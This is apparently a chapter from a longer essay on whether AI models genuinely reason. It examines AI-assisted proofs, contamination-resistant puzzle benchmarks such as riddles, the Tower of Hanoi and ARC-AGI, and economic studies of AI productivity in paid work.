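Understanding can also come later, sometimes quickly. Tao published his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample two days after the World Cup final. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", but by November he, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof that a fluid without viscosity can break down. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them, with the result on fluids without viscosity first and the one on the Riemann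 hypothesis last.

In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) is more hopeful than Huiberts and thinks some of the alarm comes from a narrow view of what mathematicians do. Tao has argued that the profession should give less credit for proving a result first and more for explaining the proof. Models might help with the explaining too, though the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) wrote in August that their effect on his own understanding had become positive only that year and was still fairly small.

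This objection is mostly about what the results are worth to people. It is weaker against the claim that the models can do something new, because an argument still has to be found even if nobody understands it, and nobody had found one for the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years.

### Informed brute force

If the models work by trying many ideas until one succeeds, a sceptic might call that brute force. Buckmaster described the Navier–Stokes result as a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses the comparison. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion in 1997, partly by examining about 200 million positions a second. But a chess program can list every legal move, whereas in mathematics only single steps of inference can be listed that way. Theorem provers such as EQP searched through those steps. Nobody can list all the ideas that might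 help with a problem about fluids.

The agents that solved Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million each. That would be small for a blind search. Suppose a proof depends on 30 decisions with ten plausible options for each, which gives 10³⁰ routes. Even if every token had tested a different route, the agents would have covered less than a billionth of a billionth of them. If they could recognise each wrong option soon after choosing it, 300 trials would be enough. Real problems fall between these two cases, so the agents must have been rejecting most bad ideas early, which requires at least a rough version of Gowers's nose.

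Claude's 650 failed ideas in August support the same conclusion, because rejecting each one took some reasoning about the problem, unlike rejecting a fuzzer's bad inputs.

"Informed brute force" is therefore a fair description of how the models use their speed, but most of what needs explaining is what makes the search "informed". The phrase also omits the people who helped with the two Millennium problems. OpenAI's researchers decided where to send the agents, and Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, so some of the judgement in those searches was theirs.

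It is also hard to know how much of the models' judgement comes from the literature. A model that produces what looks like a deep idea may have borrowed it from whoever wrote a similar argument in its training text. Gowers suggests testing this by giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have seen less mathematics, then looking for what the solved problems have in common.

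## Puzzles built to defeat memorised answers

Researchers can test more directly how much a model relies on its training text by giving it problems whose answers can't be in that text. Some take a problem that models solve well and change the names, the numbers or one condition. As with the obfuscated planning tasks, a model that works from the problem as stated should do about as well as before, while one that recalls the original answer should fail. Others invent rules that no text describes, show the model a few examples of the rules being applied, and see whether it can apply them to a new case.

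### Changing a known problem

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes several early tests in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* In one, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 what short programs would print in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In the list "orange, banana, apple", item 1 is "banana" in real Python and "orange" in the invented version. A programmer could adapt easily, but GPT-4 did much worse than on ordinary Python. It also got worse at judging whether chess moves were legal when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. Its answers were still often better than chance, so Wu's group concluded that memory and reasoning both contributed.

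Researchers at Apple tried something similar with GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, though the best ones lost very little. Adding a single irrelevant remark lowered scores far more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. A pupil might do the same, because nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer. Few of the models in this study were reasoning models, so its figures are a poor guide to how current models perform.

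These tests are meant to avoid contamination, which happens when a model trains on a benchmark's questions or close copies of them. Mitchell cites Horace He, then a student at Cornell, who found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems published before its training data ended and none of ten published afterwards. Writing new questions avoids the problem only until somebody puts them online.

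### Making a puzzle longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, reported a subtler sign of contamination. People did better on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 competition was easier, but models did worse. The researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules.

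The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest disc, the player must first shift all the others to the middle peg, then bring them back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. One disc takes 1 move, so n discs take at least 2^n − 1. Three discs need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need more than a million, though choosing the next move never gets harder.

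Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with versions that did not write a chain of thought. The researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the versions without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general way of solving such problems.

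Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that the model Claude Opus largely wrote. One of its objections is plainly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and some combinations of people can't be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but Shojaee's group had counted every attempt at these sizes as a failure. This invalidates the results for the larger River Crossing puzzles, but the objection doesn't apply to the other three puzzles. Lawsen also suggests that the models had recognised the puzzle as impossible, but gives no evidence for this.

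Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13, so an answer for 13 discs wouldn't fit within the limit. But most models failed before nine discs, which need only about 5,000 tokens, as Lawsen acknowledges. Lawsen's explanation is that the models chose to stop early, and the evidence is one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That probably explains some of the failures, but a single quotation can't show how many.

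A small chance of error on each move adds up over a long puzzle, which could explain many of the other failures. A model that gets 99% of moves right will solve a puzzle with five discs (31 moves) in 73% of attempts, one with seven discs in 28% and one with nine discs in 0.6%. This looks like a collapse on a graph, even though the model is just as accurate on each move. Accumulated errors would not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, so some of them probably did stop early.

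Lawsen's last reply is that the same models succeed when they can answer with a program. Asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is believable. It also fits with another finding. Shojaee's group reported that giving the models the method did not help them, and presented this as a weakness, but models that already knew the method would gain nothing from being told it. Still, the reply is a weak defence of the models' reasoning, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could have memorised it.

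The Apple study therefore shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long mechanical sequences by hand, but it is poor evidence that they couldn't reason. Newer models can carry out much longer sequences, as their plans in the comparison with classical planners show, though they also have a limit.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The usual answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed 30 riddles like this so they no longer needed a trick. In their version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

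Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attempted both versions of every riddle ten times. A group of 100 people attempted a few riddles each. The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the changed ones. People did better on the changed riddles (80.5%) than on the genuine ones (50.5%). In 90.8% of the cases where a model got a changed riddle wrong, it had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

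The researchers then showed each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the changed version. This is the best evidence in the study, because a model that worked only from the text in front of it should not do worse on a changed riddle just because it had memorised the original.

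The comparison with people is less fair. The models had to answer with their extended reasoning switched off and give a single answer with a one-sentence explanation, while people could take as long as they liked. Fascendini and colleagues also discarded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, but the models had evidently memorised many of the riddles, so their high score on genuine riddles is not evidence of cleverness.

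Some of the changed riddles are also strange questions, such as how many bananas a person with a completely full stomach can eat. When someone describes an ordinary event and asks how it is possible, it is reasonable to suspect a trick. But the same questions mostly didn't fool people. They mostly didn't fool Gemini 3.1 Pro either, which scored 91% across both kinds of riddle. So even without extended reasoning, not all language models have this weakness.

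The researchers conclude that current models haven't achieved flexible reasoning. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that most of these models rely heavily on familiar wording when they answer immediately. The study can't show whether a chain of thought would correct this.

### Working out a rule from a few examples

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from example pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The solver then has two attempts to draw the right output for a new input.

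For example, each input might show several grey shapes on a black background, and each output a small grid containing just one of them. In the first pair, the chosen shape is both the largest and the leftmost. In the second pair, it is again the largest but is on the right, so the rule must depend on size rather than position. Most real puzzles are more complicated, but they assume only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

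The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a method much like that of the older tools in earlier comparisons. Its author wrote a library of operations by hand. In a simplified version, these might include "separate the shapes", "keep the largest", "crop" and "mirror". The program tried one combination after another on the example inputs, looking for any that produced the example outputs. For the grey shapes, "separate the shapes, keep the largest, crop" would work, and the program would then apply it to the new input.

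With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three and ten billion of five, so searching longer sequences quickly needs much more computing power. Extra computing power doesn't help when the rule needs an idea that no combination of the operations can express, such as "continue the pattern behind the shape that hides it". A person then has to add a new operation to the library.

Early language models did even worse than this search. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, measured o1-preview at 18%. In the foundation's 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Much of the progress came from test-time training, in which a program uses the examples in each new puzzle to adjust the network's internal numbers before it answers.

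OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, which are meant for training, and each private puzzle has a different rule. But this training makes o3's scores hard to compare with those of models that weren't trained on the puzzles.

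ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined more steps in each puzzle. People took about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds, and at least two people solved each one. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81. The company Poetiq then added software that had the same model check and revise its answers repeatedly. The software and extra computing raised the score by about 23 points, to 54%, and made each puzzle nearly 40 times as expensive, at $31.

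A year later, the top scores were close to the maximum. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the latest competition scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using an openly available language model on four graphics processors with no internet access. In this system, several agents each write a program to turn the inputs into the outputs, run it on the examples and fix any errors. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

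This is still a search for a program that fits the examples, as in 2020, but nobody has to write the library of operations. If a puzzle needs a new operation, the language model writes it. The earlier program could not have done this with any amount of computing power. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping the scoring puzzles private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but not from practising on thousands of puzzles like them. A company can have a model invent new grid puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model has been trained on nearly every kind of rule.

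Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened, on purpose or by accident. The puzzle files use numbers for colours. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. The researchers say they can't tell how much this raised its score.

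Results from very small networks also suggest that a good score needs less general ability than one might think. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, far fewer than any frontier model, and no pretraining on text, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A network with only 76,000 parameters, trained only on the puzzle it was solving, scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. None of these networks could hold a conversation or fix a program. A high score from a frontier model is more impressive only because the model can also do many other things.

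### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

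A grid puzzle supplies all the evidence at the start, but in these games the player has to decide which evidence to collect, as a doctor does when choosing the next test. The scoring penalises wasted actions. For each level, it divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model used, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model gets 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%, so trying everything at random scores almost nothing.

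*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that no frontier model reached 1% at launch. The table shows how quickly this changed. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal software. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's maker designed for it.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | not reported |
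| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December results) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | not reported |

The Opus 5 figure comes from The Decoder, and the December figures come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep setting people apart from AI.

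The model is still expensive to run, at nearly $19,000 for its best run of 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

In its notes, GPT-6 Astra reduced each game to a compact notation of its own for objects, rules and planned moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a pathfinding program, then added combat rules, a model of the guards' patrols, and finally a program that compared its predictions with what happened. The foundation observes that its human testers had no such tools, so that result reflects both the model and its software. But the model wrote the software itself, a job that competitors did in 2020.

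### Separating the model from its setup

In spring 2026 the foundation analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributes scores below 1% to the errors this analysis identified. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave a different explanation for the poor results of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time with only brief notes to help. The setup also dropped the oldest part of the game's record when the record grew too long.

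OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the deleted history with a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many tokens. These settings are not specific to puzzles, and a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Chollet accepted such settings as fair, as long as testers report them along with the cost.

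Memory made an even larger difference to GPT-6 Astra. Without the adapter, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort. But the settings can't explain the whole improvement. With the same kind of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on private games that the foundation designed to be harder. Most of that difference must come from the model, including whatever its makers trained it on.

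Someone who designs software for these particular games supplies part of the solution, much as the 2020 library's author did. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test that program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The researchers could study those games beforehand, and they reran the low-scoring ones with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Software that a Duke University team built for Opus 4.6 raised the model's score on one public game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another.

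Practice is the hardest factor to measure. The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones to limit the effect of practice, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format without saying so. The rise from 0.5% to 81.2% under the standard setup is an improvement in the models, but outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from a general ability to learn new rules and how much from experience with small puzzle games.

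### What a failure shows

People fail these tests too. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, by which it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. It revised or dropped games that did not meet this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

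The twelve people's failure to finish the harder game doesn't show that they can't reason, since they may have missed one idea or lost patience. Across all the games, unsuccessful attempts were typically shorter than successful ones (5.9 minutes against 8.1), so some people probably gave up, as some models seem to have done with the Tower of Hanoi.

A failure is more informative when the same solver passes a version of the problem that differs only in being familiar. If a model gets the original riddle right and the easier, changed version wrong, its first answer probably depended on memory. But this is evidence only about how the model handled that riddle under those conditions. People also reason better about familiar things, and we don't conclude that they never reason.

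A failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the problem is solvable and the model has enough room to answer and access to its earlier work. River Crossing with six pairs is unsolvable, and the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 gives models only partial access to their earlier work. Even when all three conditions are met, a failure is evidence only about that model at that time. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027, to test whether models can create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

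The kind of mistake may matter more than the number. Across both versions of the riddles, the models and people had similar average scores, 67.9% and 65.8%. But people tended to miss the tricks, while the models tended to see tricks in riddles that had none. Someone who relies on a model can't assume that it will fail where a person would, and may not think to check an answer that any person would have got right.

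## Paid work: time saved and new ability

Most people who use AI at work want to finish a job they already know how to do, so economists have mostly studied how much time the models save. Time savings matter to employers, but they are weak evidence of whether the models can do something that earlier tools could not.

### Why a new ability has no percentage

Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand and six hours with a model. Using the model saves 40% of the time and raises output per hour by 67%, from a tenth of a job to a sixth. If the job took one hour with the model, output per hour would rise by 900%. However large the increase, it is still a productivity gain, because the worker could have produced the same thing without the model by working longer.

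If nobody available could do the job at any price, output without the model is zero no matter how many hours people work. A percentage gain can't be calculated from a baseline of zero.

Whether a model adds a new ability or only saves time depends on which workers count as available. A charity with no programmer and no money to hire one gains an ability if a model can build its booking system. The economy as a whole already has millions of programmers, so at that scale the model has only made booking systems cheaper.

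Workplace studies nearly always measure time saved because they need a comparison. Researchers give an AI tool to some workers but not others, and compare how much each group gets done. The group without the tool has to be able to finish the work, or there would be no time to compare, so the design excludes any job that people can't do unaided. Employers' records have the same gap, since they cover work that the firm already does.

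### Customer support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents who answered technical questions from a software company's business customers. The company gave the agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. It did so in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and the least skilled agents gained most, 34% in the 2023 version of the study, while the most experienced gained very little.

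The AI assistant seems to have passed on the better agents' habits to novices, much as GPT-4o drew usable guidance from expert tutors' replies. A novice who solves a problem they couldn't have solved without the assistant has gained an ability, but the company hasn't, because it could have passed the customer to a better agent.

Even the agents probably gained mostly speed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a similar field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, notes that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found little average change in the share of problems resolved. That share should have risen if many agents had started solving problems they couldn't solve before. But *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of the literature, reports better problem resolution among newer and less skilled agents, so they may have gained some new ability even though the average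 changed little. The Alibaba experiment also suggests that an assistant can disrupt the work of the best agents, who have the least to learn from it.

### Experienced programmers

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which developers chose their own tasks. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, which means about 16% less output per hour. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Their misjudgement is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

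The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, which means they produced about 22% more per hour. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

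METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Even a few missing tasks like that can hide most of the gain. Suppose AI shortens nine of a developer's tasks from ten hours to nine each, and a tenth from 20 hours to two. The total falls from 110 hours to 83, so output per hour rises by 33%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, the measured total falls from 90 hours to 81, a gain of only 11%. A reanalysis of METR's data is consistent with this, though it can't recover the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated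 a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected to go substantially faster with AI.

One developer in the study did not finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others told METR that they now attempt different kinds of tasks because they have AI agents. If a developer could do a task without AI but would skip it instead, no figure for the time saved would be accurate.

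### GDPval and the cost of checking

Another way to study paid work is to compare finished products. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabeled work by the models and by an expert. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 2025 models tested, to be as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time.

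Somebody still has to check which results are good, so this figure doesn't mean that the model could take over 47.6% of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a setup where an expert tries the model, reviews the result and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough. Suppose the task takes seven hours by hand, reviewing takes one hour, and the model succeeds 47.6% of the time. The expert always spends one hour on review and has a 52.4% chance of spending another seven on the task, for an average of 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours. Output per hour therefore rises by about 50%. In this example, trying the model first would waste time if its success rate were below one in seven.

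The calculation assumes that the expert notices every bad result. This is a strong assumption, because GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

GDPval also leaves out most of the work of formulating the task. The prompt explains the whole task and comes with the necessary files, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Models performed worse when the researchers gave them less context.

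Epoch AI has tested models on work closer to an ordinary job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's marking scheme, though a report with that score can still need a lot of rewriting. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

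### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. It uses 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. A professional had already completed each one. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200, though the largest projects took more than 100 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people then compare its work with the professional's. The work passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

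| Agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Summer 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Summer 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Summer 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The summer figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In a little over a year, the best result rose from 6 projects to 99.

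Some of the early rise came from a better setup. By the summer, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that helped create the index, was giving each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work until it had no more objections or the money ran out. But Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 in the same set of results, and a difference that large probably comes mostly from the model.

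The failures of 2025 were often crude. Mazeika and colleagues read the judges' comments from about 400 evaluations and found that 45.6% of the agents' work was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete and 17.6% had problems such as corrupted files. Some of the work had more than one of these faults. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house changed its appearance from one picture to the next.

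By the summer, some failures were much harder to spot. A client had asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked good at first, but the prongs that hold the stone were too crude for professional work. For a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge, the agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%.

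These examples are older than Fable 5.2, which still failed 141 projects, perhaps in different ways. In the summer results, at least, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They needed only minutes for some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a professional may do quickly. How long a job takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

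Mazeika's team argues that AI differs in kind from earlier automation because it isn't built for one task. Electronic calculators replaced human calculators, but they couldn't do the other jobs those people retrained for. When AI scored 2.5% on the index, this was mostly a prediction. A single model that completes 99 varied projects is much better evidence of generality, even if its successes still cluster in certain categories, as the early ones did in audio, images, writing and simple web graphics. But freelancers had already completed every project on the index, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a model could do a job that no person could.

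The index also reports autoflation, the percentage by which the bill for all 240 projects would fall if clients always bought the cheapest acceptable version. Suppose ten projects cost $200 each and a model can complete four of them for $50 each. The bill falls from $2,000 to $1,400, or by 30%. This overstates the saving for a client who doesn't know in advance which four will succeed. Trying the model on all ten costs $500, and paying freelancers for the six failures costs another $1,200, so the client saves 15%. Autoflation also leaves out any project that a client would commission only once the price had fallen to $50, because the list of projects is fixed.

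### Rewriting programs that already worked

Companies have long put off rewriting large programs in a different programming language because the new version mostly does what the old one did, and the programmers could spend the time adding features instead. Some of these rewrites became cheap during 2026.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. At a guessed rate of 200 lines translated and tested per day, one programmer would need about 2,675 working days, and a team of 12 would need about a year.

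GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's code, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines. The rewrite took about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

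A team of programmers could have done both jobs, so compared with people, the models brought a productivity gain. They look more novel compared with older translation software. C2Rust, for example, converts programs from the language C to Rust by fixed rules, but its output keeps the structure of the original and lacks many of the safety checks that make people want Rust, so somebody has to rewrite it by hand. Rewriting an existing program also suits a model unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do and its tests can check much of the result.

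The value of using AI is easy to exaggerate when nobody would have paid for the work otherwise. If a rewrite would cost $1.5 million by hand and $200,000 with AI, and is worth $500,000 to the company, then using AI leaves the company $300,000 better off. The $1.3 million difference in cost overstates the gain, because the company would never have spent $1.5 million on the rewrite. Percentage gains in speed have the same problem when the job would otherwise have been left undone.

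### Whether lower costs change what people attempt

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that its newest models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". A migration moves software to a new language or system, as the Bun rewrite did. "Infeasible" here probably means that the work would have taken too many people too long, so the claim is about saving labor.

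Alberto Chierici gives a smaller example in Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*. He had put off adding a feature to a health app he built for his wife because the feature had to encrypt some data, keep other data on the device and comply with European privacy law. Earlier models had repeatedly failed to build it properly. With Claude Fable 5, he finished it in about an hour and a half. A specialist firm could presumably have built it years ago, but few people would hire one for an app with so few users.

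Freelance markets may show the same thing on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets, involve more hours and combine skills in new ways. This is only weak evidence that clients have become more ambitious. We might expect smaller budgets if clients were using AI only to buy the same work for less, but AI-related projects could be larger for other reasons, such as the difficulty of connecting a model to a company's existing software.

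A large enough saving in time seems likely to change what people attempt, but this can happen without any new kind of reasoning. Before the spreadsheet program VisiCalc came out in 1979, someone who changed one figure in a paper budget had to recalculate every total that depended on it. VisiCalc did only arithmetic that a clerk could have done, but it let a manager try dozens of budgets in an afternoon, and many did things with budgets that they would never have bothered to do before.

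The distinction between saving time and adding a new ability is harder to maintain when there aren't enough people to hire. Skilled reviewers could have found many of the software flaws that Anthropic's models reported in 2026, but there probably aren't enough reviewers to have searched all that code within months. So each finding might be a productivity gain even though no budget could have paid for the whole search.

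### What national figures can show

If AI were making most workers much faster, national statistics should eventually reflect it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

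Furman also estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. The gain is small relative to the investment because most of the money goes on imports. These estimates don't measure what the models can do, since the construction would have added just as much to GDP if the finished buildings had stood empty.

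Even a big improvement in some tasks has a modest effect on a whole economy. Suppose AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 40%, as in the ten-hour job, and those tasks make up 5% of all working hours. That saves 2% of all working hours, so output per hour rises by about 2% if people use the freed time as productively as the rest. Spread over four years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other things on productivity.

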